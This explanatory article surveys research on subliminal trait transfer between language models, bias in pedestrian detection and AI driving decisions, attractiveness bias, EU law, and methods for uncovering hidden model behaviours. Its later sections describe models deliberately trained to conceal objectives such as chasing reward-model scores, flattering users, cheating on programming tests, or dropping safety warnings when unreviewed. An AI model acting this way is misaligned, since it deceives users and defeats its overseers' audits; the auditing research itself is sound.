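OpenAI filtered out training data that contained creature words, which works only if those words are what transmits the habit. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt telling it that it loves owls.
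2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but properly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student", which is a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), these students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. Some teachers passed on a tendency towards harmful behaviour rather than a favourite animal.

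The teacher and the student normally have to start from the same *weights* (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or from models that behave very similarly, so the lists don't seem to contain a code that any model could read. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones in their replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Its AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

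Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation for how the preference passes from teacher to student. As a model processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. The researchers measured how a prompt such as "You love cats" changed these activations on average. Adding this average change, called a *steering vector*, to the activations of an unprompted model makes it behave much as if it had received the prompt. A student trained on the teacher's number lists developed a closely matching change in its own activations. When the researchers reversed that change, more than half of the student's new preference disappeared. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the preference.

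This would explain why the starting weights matter, because different models represent the same concept with different activations. Adding a trait's vector to a model made it better at predicting number lists written by a copy of itself with that trait. But when the researchers tried this across two different models, Qwen and OLMo, adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. Shared starting weights may not always be necessary, however. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ordinary written text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different designs.

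### Replications and a dispute about the cause

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect, but its strength varied greatly. Training one Qwen model on number lists from a teacher told to love Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him as the favourite politician from about 0.06% to 78%. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers told to love those animals. Preferences also passed through sequences of chess moves, though more weakly. A third model family, Ministral, showed almost no effect with any trait or task.

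*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that subliminal learning depends on fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. The "rank" determines how many numbers are added. The preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

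The effect also depended on using the same prompt in training and testing. One student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to transmit behaviour.

Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, but they see it as a case of something more general. In their experiments, students learned the teacher's steering vector even when it was random and had no recognisable meaning. Some of this also happened, less consistently, when all the weights were trained. Neither study can establish what happened in Cloud and colleagues' strongest experiments, because those used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method and no longer offers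 the models they used.

A test that finds no unwanted habit may also be misleading. Vo and colleagues trained ten models in a chain. Each started as a fresh copy of the same original model and learned from number lists written by the model before it. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer. The share fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted towards those of the teachers that mentioned owls. The researchers had picked two of their three chains because an unusually large share of the teacher's lists passed the filter, so the figures don't describe a typical chain.

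Testing students only for the teacher's known trait can miss other changes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher with one trait affected other traits in its students and found recurring patterns. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes looking for an unknown trait by comparing how a student's weights change when it is trained on different datasets from the same teacher. Each dataset teaches different skills, so a weight change common to all of them may reflect the trait.

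None of these studies tested OpenAI's models for a hidden tendency to mention goblins. The creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data were visible in the text, so a word filter could remove them. But if OpenAI trained a new model on filtered answers from a model with this tendency, and the two shared their starting weights, some of the tendency could in principle survive. A developer could avoid that risk by using a model without the tendency to write the training data.

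## What follows when a system acts on people's appearance

A car that honks at strangers because of how they look affects people who never agreed to deal with it, whereas OpenAI's goblins irritated people who had chosen to use ChatGPT. A sudden honk on a road can also make somebody stop, jump or look the wrong way.

### Warnings that people learn to ignore

A horn works only while people take it to mean danger. Suppose the car that learned from human drivers meets the 10,000 pedestrians who are in no danger and another 100 who are, and it honks at all 100 of those in danger. If it picks its actions at random according to the model's probabilities, it also honks at about 125 of the others, so 44% of its honks signal danger. If it honks whenever the probability is above 5%, it honks at 1,000 of the others, and the share drops to 9%.

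People adjust to how often alarms are genuine. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants a task to work on while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten participants responded to the alarms roughly as often as the alarms were genuine. Pedestrians who behaved the same way would react to about one in eleven of the second car's honks and could ignore a genuine warning.

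Trained people who have other information may cope better with false alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied collision alerts in American air traffic control. Although 45% of the alerts were false, the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts neglected the true ones or responded to them later. The controllers had often begun to resolve the conflict before the alert sounded. A pedestrian can also look round to check a honk, but that takes up the time the honk was meant to save. Neither study tested car horns, so the size of the effect on a street is a guess.

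### Whom the car detects

A car can only warn or brake for people its vision software has detected. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) labelled the people in 8,311 street images by sex and as children or adults, then tested eight pedestrian detectors on the images. On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points, though it widened at night, when the detectors missed more women.

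For skin tone, the revised 2024 paper reports a gap of only 0.44 points. The first version reported 7.5 points, and news reports in 2023 spread that larger figure. Neither figure is conclusive, because only one of the four image collections had enough dark-skinned people to compare. In the related task of face detection, *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether detection works better for women or men, but that in all of them it tends to work worse for dark-skinned people.

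More recently, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of posture in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. They ran eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, had their elbows straight or were seen from the side. The side view matters most because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on. Detection also suffered more when the lower body was hidden than when the head was.

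Miss rates varied widely between detectors. At one setting, Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6% of the pedestrians and ALFNet missed 34.1%. Cascade R-CNN also had the smallest differences between postures, so accuracy and equal treatment didn't conflict here. The study didn't compare demographic groups, so Li and colleagues' figures are the better guide to those, although the detectors they tested are now several years old.

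*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American insurers' institute IIHS, describes tests suggesting that some automatic braking systems fail to recognise people in clothing that makes them conspicuous to human drivers. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports tests by the motoring organisation AAA in which braking systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2025, compared with none in 2019. The effects of high-visibility clothing in the AAA tests ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Such clothing may therefore unintentionally make road workers less safe in front of some cars.

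### Whom the car stops for

Some researchers now use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models treat pedestrians differently depending on who they are, once they have been detected. They turned photographs of people about to cross into 3,157 written scenarios, removed any mention of who the person was, then added one characteristic at a time and asked the models whether the car should stop.

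Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text didn't indicate their sex, but for 61% when it described them as female. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama 3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and for nearly everybody else. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men, and GPT-4o's differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The models' biases differed, but all of them stopped less often for paralysed pedestrians.

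That last result may have a less sinister explanation, because a description of a paralysed pedestrian about to walk across the road is contradictory. Cars also don't receive written descriptions of each pedestrian's sex or religion. Yoldas and colleagues therefore tested models that take in pictures, using only scenes in which the model itself had judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. Even then, the typical rate of stopping ranged from 1% to 30%, depending on the model. These models aren't fit to drive, so the differences in how they treat groups are weak evidence about commercial cars. The tests didn't include attractiveness.

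### Answers that change with a beauty filter

The most direct evidence on attractiveness comes from Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty and the Bias*. They took photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions and identical clothing, then used a popular selfie app's beauty filter to make a second version of each. Human raters had found 96.1% of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less so. Seven open models that accept pictures then received each version and chose between two answers, such as whether the person was "confident" or "insecure".

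The questions covered 91 such pairs of jobs, traits and circumstances. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in four orders. They repeated the procedure with three random seeds, for about seven million prompts in total. They counted a pair as affected if the answers for the filtered and unfiltered faces differed by more than chance would readily explain.

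Averaged over the models, this happened in 86.2% of the pairs according to the paper's abstract and 83.8% according to its results section. The paper also gives two figures, 94.8% and 92.6%, for the *attractiveness halo effect*, the tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues such as honesty. It doesn't explain the discrepancies, but the lower figures are safer because they match the averages of the seven models' separate results. The effect was stronger for women's faces in every model.

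These percentages don't measure how many decisions changed. With 462 faces in each version and 12 answers per face, a small shift can count as an effect, so a model could be "affected" in most pairs while giving nearly everyone the same answer as before. The filter may also change more than attractiveness. Gulati and colleagues note that such filters make people look younger and reduce differences between ethnic groups' faces, and either change could alter an answer.

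The models also had no way to decline. A sensible reply to "Is this person trustworthy?" is that a photograph can't show it. Forcing a model to choose can exaggerate its bias, because it may fall back on a weak association that it would otherwise never express. *FairLens* (2026) offers "Cannot tell" as an option in 38 multiple-choice questions about hiring, law and healthcare. It also found that open-ended questions could draw out reasoning based on appearance from models that reliably chose "Cannot tell", so allowing models to abstain can hide bias.

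The seven models were small, with 4 to 13 billion parameters, and the photographs' licences did not allow the images to be sent to commercial services. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models, including GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. Four models rated 102 faces from 1 to 7, and the study compared their ratings with those of 2,513 people. The models' average ratings ranged from 4.4 to 5.2, compared with 3.0 for people, but three of the four models ranked the faces in an order closer to the average human ranking than a typical person's was. People rated men's faces 0.65 points lower than women's, while the models rated them about 0.1 to 0.2 points lower.

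The researchers work for a company that sells beauty advice, and their study has not yet been peer-reviewed. Its models only gave ratings, so it shows that information about attractiveness is available to current systems. The study didn't test whether that information affects their decisions about hiring or sounding a horn.

### How generated faces affect real ones

A preference for attractive faces can enter a system through rewards, as a preference for long answers does. People who compare AI-generated pictures tend to choose the one with the more attractive face, according to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026). Reward models trained on those choices learn the same preference, and image generators trained with those reward models produce faces that are more attractive and less varied.

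In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 finished image generators with prompts that gave details such as a job or a nationality but did not mention looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, human raters judged the faces to be more attractive than those in photographs of real people. In newer versions of the generator Midjourney, this gap appeared to shrink according to automatic scores but grew according to human ratings.

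The generators also widened racial differences in scores. A scorer trained on the SCUT-FBP5500 ratings placed White faces 0.61 standard deviations above Black faces in generated images, compared with 0.23 in photographs. A fixed bias towards White faces in the scorer would affect both sets equally, so it can't explain the whole gap in the generated images.

In a second experiment, 570 people assessed job applicants. Participants who first saw applicants with AI-generated faces chosen for their attractiveness then rated applicants with ordinary photographs, which no AI system had processed, as less employable and less trustworthy than other participants did. They also put fewer of them forward for interview. Seeing retouched photographs of real people had no such effect.

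Appearance can also affect how accurately a system classifies someone's gender. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, generated 13,200 faces from prompts such as "attractive Black woman" or "unhappy White man" and ran three gender classifiers on them. InsightFace correctly classified 94.6% of the "attractive" women but 73.0% of the "unattractive" ones, while its accuracy for men stayed around 85%. DeepFace classified only 11.7% of the "unhappy" women as women. The third, FairFace, stayed above 90% for every group, so such failures aren't inevitable.

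The experiment treated the gender word in the prompt as the correct answer, so if the generator drew an "unhappy woman" with an ambiguous face, a wrong guess was counted as a classifier error. The researchers think the classifiers may have made errors because the "unattractive" women often lacked make-up, which such programs are known to rely on. If so, the classifiers were using make-up as a shortcut for gender. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, a follow-up with twice as many faces, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) again found more errors for women, especially those with negative descriptions. They also found that a newer generator, given no description of a woman's looks, produced faces closer to its "attractive" women than to its "unattractive" ones. It didn't do this for men.

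### Unequal treatment when sex is not an input

CelebA's annotators labelled 67.9% of the women and 27.9% of the men attractive. Suppose that a car's classifier produces the same shares on a street, and that the car honks at everybody it classifies as attractive. The *rate ratio* compares how often the two sexes get honked at:

rate ratio = (honks at women / women passed) / (honks at men / men passed) = 0.679 / 0.279 = 2.4

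A woman is then 2.4 times as likely as a man to be honked at. If equal numbers of each walk past, women get 71% of the honks. The car never receives anyone's sex as an input, and it treats a man and a woman with the same "attractive" value the same way.

Honking less often hardly changes this. Earlier, drivers honked at 8% of attractive pedestrians and 0.5% of the others:

| Car's behaviour | Honks per 1,000 women | Honks per 1,000 men | Rate ratio |
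|---|---|---|---|
| Honks at everyone classified as attractive | 679 | 279 | 2.4 |
| Honks at the drivers' rates | 56 | 26 | 2.2 |

The figures would differ on real streets, because people walking to work don't resemble celebrities in publicity photographs. Who is harmed also depends on what the system does. The classifier that would burden women on the street would put men at a disadvantage if an employer used it to choose whom to interview. If the employer's software invited everyone labelled "attractive", men would be invited at 41% of the women's rate. A rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 treats anything below 80% as evidence of discrimination in hiring.

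*Proxy discrimination* is unequal treatment of a protected group through a feature that stands in for membership of that group. Lawyers and researchers disagree about how close the connection has to be. On a narrow reading, the system must use the feature because it carries information about the group. The car meets that definition if the recorded drivers honked at women and the model used "attractive" because it helped to predict who was a woman. If the drivers honked at good-looking people of both sexes and the labels favoured women, the unequal result is a side effect and the car doesn't meet the definition, although the same women are honked at in both cases.

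### A judgement nobody can disprove

Attractiveness is subjective, so a woman the car honks at can't prove that it misclassified her. She and the company could each find people who agree with them about whether the label fits.

She can still object to the criterion itself, on the ground that looks have nothing to do with collisions. But she has to know that looks were the criterion, and she can't tell that from a single honk. At the drivers' rates in the table, an investigator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence would need records of about 700 encounters with each sex, which the company has but a pedestrian doesn't.

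Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the personal data that a company holds about them and have errors corrected. If a company stored a classifier's "attractive" value with a woman's picture, she could ask to see it. Getting it corrected would be harder, because the value may be an accurate record of the classifier's output.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates *biometric categorisation*, which means assigning people to categories on the basis of data about their bodies or behaviour, such as images of their faces. Three sets of rules could apply to an attractiveness classifier:

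| Rule | Applies from | Reaches an attractiveness classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | 2 February 2025 | No, unless it is used to infer one of these |
| Duty to tell people that a biometric categorisation system is being used on them | 2 August 2026 | Probably |
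| Duties for "high-risk" systems that infer sensitive or protected characteristics | 2 December 2027 | Probably not |

The high-risk duties include risk management, data quality checks and human oversight. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The Act's preamble ties the sensitive characteristics to those the GDPR specially protects, such as ethnic origin and health. Neither attractiveness nor sex is among them. But an employer's software for assessing applicants counts as high-risk because of its purpose, so an attractiveness score inside it would still be subject to the duties.

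The definition covers systems whose purpose is to assign people to categories. It fits a car with an output named "attractive" much better than a car that spreads the same information over thousands of unlabelled numbers. The rules are therefore less likely to apply to the second car, where engineers also find the fault harder to detect.

When an AI system is a safety component of a vehicle that needs official approval, the Act leaves nearly all the requirements to the EU's vehicle legislation. If the software that sounds the horn counts as such a component, which seems likely for a self-driving car, even the duty to inform people may not apply to it.

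### Where appearance is a protected ground

Most discrimination laws don't mention looks, but some do. France added physical appearance to its list of protected grounds in 2001, and Belgium's 2007 law covers physical characteristics. The Australian state of Victoria protects "physical features", and Washington, D.C. protects "personal appearance", including dress and grooming. Michigan and New York City protect height and weight, which would help somebody a system treats worse for being fat, but not somebody it treats worse for the shape of their nose.

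These laws generally apply to particular dealings, such as employment, housing or the supply of services. French criminal law, for example, punishes an employer who refuses to hire someone because of their looks, or a business that refuses to serve them for that reason. A robotaxi that drove past would-be passengers it classified as unattractive would come close to refusing them service. But a pedestrian it honks at hasn't asked for a service, so hasn't been refused one.

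Sex discrimination law has the same limit. EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A rate ratio of 2.4 would be strong evidence of the disadvantage, and a company would find it very hard to justify honking at attractive people as a safety measure. But the directive on equal treatment outside work concerns access to goods and services, so a court would first have to accept that it covers passers-by.

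### What the person honked at could claim

The honking is easier to challenge under traffic law. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries have adopted, allows drivers in built-up areas to sound the horn only to avoid an accident. California allows it only when reasonably necessary for safe driving, and since July 2026 its police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. A complaint under these rules would have to show that there was no danger, but not why the car honked. The pedestrian gets no compensation, though the notices would create a record of where and when the car sounded its horn.

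If the honk makes somebody fall and break a wrist, they can seek compensation. A new EU directive on defective products explicitly includes software and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still cover cars sold before then. The injured person has to show that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the harm. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the recordings that a pedestrian otherwise never sees. Someone who was only startled or insulted would have no claim under the directive.

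## Finding a behaviour nobody thought to test for

A pedestrian who hears a self-driving car honk once can't work out why it did. The car's engineers can run the same scene through the software twice with only one feature changed, and repeat this thousands of times, but they first need to suspect the right feature.

### Testing a feature that somebody suspects

Suppose an engineer suspects summer clothing. She takes scenes in which nobody is in danger and makes two versions of each, one with the pedestrian in a swimsuit and one with the same pedestrian in an overcoat. A simulator can give both figures the same path, speed and lighting. She runs the horn software on every version and calculates:

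effect of the feature = honk rate with the feature − honk rate without it

Yang and colleagues used this counterfactual test to detect needless web searches. If the car honks at 3% of the swimsuits and 1% of the overcoats, the effect is 2 percentage points.

When honks are this rare, she needs many scenes to rule out chance. If she uses separate scenes for the two kinds of clothing, with honk rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number she needs:

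scenes per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

3% against 1%: 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0099) / 0.02² = about 765 scenes per group

0.3% against 0.1%: 7.85 × (0.00299 + 0.00100) / 0.002² = about 7,800 scenes per group

If a car honks three times as often at one group as at another, a test needs about ten times as many scenes to detect the difference when honks are ten times rarer. The scenes also have to be independent. 765 video frames of the same woman crossing the same road amount to little more than one observation.

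Showing each scene in both versions reduces the number of scenes needed, because the test depends only on those where the car changes its decision. If the swimsuit adds honks and never prevents one, six changed decisions are enough, since six changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If the car honks in 3% of scenes with the swimsuit and 1% without it, about 400 pairs give an 80% chance of finding at least six changes.

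Attractiveness is harder to test than clothing because no single edit changes only attractiveness. The beauty filter that Gulati and colleagues used, for example, probably also made people look younger.

### Edited pictures can add cues of their own

An editing program that replaces an overcoat with a swimsuit also has to generate skin, a body outline and new shadows. It may blur the edges or brighten the picture, and the car could react to any of these changes. To test whether the editing itself affects the honk rate, the engineer can have the same program replace the overcoat with a different overcoat. If the honk rate also rises with the new overcoat, the editing causes at least part of the increase.

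Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked vision-language models whether a certain object was present in ordinary and altered photographs. When ordinary photographs contained neither the object nor something that often accompanies it, a model called Qwen2-VL wrongly reported the object 1.8% of the time. When the companion was present without the object, the rate was 13.5%. The researchers also took photographs that did contain the object and deleted the patches showing it before the model processed them. The rates rose to 15.1% without the companion and 35.3% with it.

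The estimated effect of the companion was therefore 20 points with the altered pictures, compared with 12 with the ordinary ones. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contained different photographs. Hosseini and colleagues think the altered pictures were harder because they were unlike anything the model had been trained on. The position of the gap might also have revealed the missing object.

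### Sorting mistakes into groups

If nobody suspects clothing, the engineer can look for what the car's mistakes have in common. A neural network turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A clustering program then groups mistakes with similar embeddings, and a person looks at each group and tries to name it. *Domino* (2022) defines this task with the example of a medical classifier that does badly at detecting collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains. *VISLIX* (2025) clustered the mistakes of software that detects cars and found one group showing an airport and another featuring motorcycles.

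People looking at a group of pictures can easily misjudge where a model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants groups of pictures in which a detector often missed an object, and asked them to describe where it failed. The researchers then measured the detector's accuracy on new pictures matching each of the 180 descriptions. Participants were more often right about groups from two clustering programs than about random collections of mistakes. But descriptions that fitted most of a group's pictures were no more likely to be correct than those that fitted fewer, and different people often described the same group differently.

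A group of similar failures can mislead because it leaves out the successes. Twenty needless honks might all involve women in sun hats, even though the car passed 500 other women in sun hats silently. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that this is a problem with clustering in general, because a model that does badly on a discovered group often does not do badly on every case that fits the group's description.

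A newer method, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts by having a language model propose conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A vision-language model then scores how well each object, detected or missed, matches each condition. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises.

To test the method, three experts defined 21 kinds of detection error in a collection of about 12,000 pictures, including street scenes recorded from a car. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for each kind belonged to that kind, compared with 63% for the best rival and 28% for an adapted clustering method. The test was easier than real use because the researchers had corrected every error outside these 21 kinds. Zhang and colleagues also note that the method may miss failures that are rare in the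 test data. An engineer with no summer recordings would not find the clothing rule this way.

These methods also depend on a correct list of mistakes. If the recorded drivers honked at attractive people, those honks are labelled as right answers, so the analysis misses the car's copies of them. To catch these, the engineer would have to cluster all the honks, or judge each one by whether it warned somebody of a danger.

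### Heat maps and what they leave open

A *heat map* marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a system's answer. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to show that their horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. They also clustered the maps, because looking through thousands one at a time is slow. If the classifier recognises most horses by their bodies but some by a tag in the corner, the maps that highlight the corner form a separate group.

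Heat maps work well for the horse classifier because the tag and the horse are in different places in the image. They are less useful for the honking car, since "honk when a collision threatens" and "honk at people in summer clothes" both depend on the pedestrian. A bright patch over someone's body could mean the car is responding to their clothing, posture or walking direction.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tried to name the important parts of sound recordings. They trained five classifiers on data in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. To find out which classifiers had learned a shortcut, they tested each with and without the extra sound. Four did significantly worse without it. The fifth, trained on dogs with a ticking clock, did not, so it served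 as a control.

The method has four steps:

1. A program silences different parts of each recording and measures how the classifier's output changes.
2. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording and silences the rest.
3. Six audio-language models describe what remains.
4. A language model picks out the concepts that recur across 30 recordings, and the researchers keep those supported by at least three of the six models.

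The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, reporting "Laughter" for applause, "Male Speech" for cars and "Speaking" for liquids. For birds recorded with wind, it gave only "Continuous Sound". It correctly reported no clock for the dogs, which were the control.

The output contained other errors, though. The audio-language models mistook some applause for an "Explosion" and a small dog's high-pitched noises for "Sneezing". The researchers could dismiss these errors because they knew which sounds they had paired. An engineer without that knowledge would have to listen to the recordings or test each concept.

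### Asking a language model for suspects

Researchers can also use a language model to suggest cues before anybody looks at the mistakes. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 list things that commonly appear alongside an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. They then used an object detector to rank real photographs of hydrants by how clearly they showed a road, and compared how often a vision-language model recognised the hydrants in the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs.

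They repeated this for up to 32 cues per object and kept the cue with the largest difference. In everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the chosen cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent, averaged across kinds of object. Picking the largest of many differences somewhat exaggerates the gap, but a comparison with a random baseline suggests that chance doesn't explain it.

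Because the photographs are real, they contain no editing traces, but they may differ in more than the cue. Hydrants away from roads could be smaller or partly hidden. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that such a comparison measures a correlation and doesn't establish that the cue changes the answer. In their work on text classifiers such as BERT, they combined automatic suggestions with edits. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither.

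A language model read training examples without their labels and suggested superficial patterns, such as the second sentence containing "never". It wrote a short piece of code for each pattern that could check any example for it. The researchers ran the code on the training data and kept the patterns that were associated with a particular answer in two separate parts of the data. They also corrected for the number of patterns tested, because testing 20 patterns with no real link to the answer at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average.

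To test whether a classifier used a pattern, the researchers had another language model rewrite examples to remove it without changing the correct answer. They used code to confirm that the pattern was gone and a third model to check that the meaning was intact. They then measured how much the classifier's output changed.

Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, on six. Neither model relied on the combination of a word such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. When the task was to judge whether a reviewer liked a film, 13 patterns had enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Those patterns consisted of words that express an opinion, so they were part of the task rather than shortcuts.

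People checked 100 of the rewritten examples and found that 94 had kept the right answer. But Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of a text fixed. When an example contained several patterns, the edit removed them together, so the effect measured for each pattern is an upper limit.

The method can also miss important cues. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, it found patterns covering six of the eight identity groups that people had annotated, but missed "male" and "female". A team that relied on a similar search to check the honking car might overlook that it treats men and women differently. The method also can't find anything that is hard to express as a short program, so it would probably miss attractiveness.

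### Looking inside the model

Engineers can also examine a model's activations with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from them. To probe the car, an engineer would show it photographs of faces that people had rated for attractiveness, record its activations and train a probe on some of them. If the probe accurately predicts the ratings of faces it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about attractiveness.

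Hosseini and colleagues used simple classifiers of this kind to find out where their models' dependence on surroundings came from. They trained the classifiers to recognise objects from the output of the visual component, before any language processing. On average, the classifiers recognised objects about 6 percentage points more often when the usual surroundings were present, so some of the dependence already existed in the visual component.

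A probe only looks for concepts that somebody has chosen. A *sparse autoencoder* instead tries to split activations into readable parts without a list of concepts. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, and its training minimises:

loss = (difference between the original and rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises lost information, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero. People or a language model then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. One feature might respond to faces with make-up and another to wet roads.

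Finding a feature for attractiveness would not show that it makes the car honk. The vision software may have learned the feature from ordinary photographs before anybody trained the horn component, and the horn component might ignore it. The engineer can test whether the feature matters by forcing it to zero, as with a named output. The result can still be ambiguous if the feature also carries information about age or clothing.

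Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, measured how much tools that read a language model's activations help to explain its behaviour. They gave AI agents a transcript of a conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter a particular behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three such tools, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions.

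The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely linked them. Outputs from the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, included the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where changing the prompt altered the behaviour. The agents could read activations but not change them, so the study is not evidence against experiments that switch a feature off. It also covered only behaviours whose cause could be found by changing the prompt, and the tools may be more useful where that isn't possible.

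### Searching for behaviours that researchers have planted

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and ask others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

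A game with people is hard to repeat, because nobody can search again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The behaviours included flattering every user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten final guesses each time. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

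With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. In that tool, a second model wrote many varied document openings, and the model under investigation continued them. The technique gave no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself, partly because the agent did not try it in two thirds of those attempts.

Sparse autoencoders made little difference across the full set of models, but they helped in one case. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation only when discussing particular laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, though three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles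 and code.

The results also depended strongly on how the researchers had made the models. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing it. The agent succeeded in only 22.2% of attempts on these models, averaged over all the tools. Real habits might be even harder to find, because a short, specialised round of training can leave unusually clear traces in a model.

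Another approach is to measure how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if a model already shows a behaviour in some rare situation, it should need little training to show it everywhere. They fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a behaviour, but adjusted only a small random share of the numbers that fine-tuning would normally change. No model learned anything if they adjusted too few, but every model learned the behaviour if they adjusted all of them.

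The researchers first tested this on five models with planted behaviours, such as leaving out warnings about danger when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answer. None of ten kinds of prompting attack could distinguish these models from five controls without the behaviours. When the researchers adjusted 5% of the numbers, each model with a planted behaviour showed it more strongly than its control.

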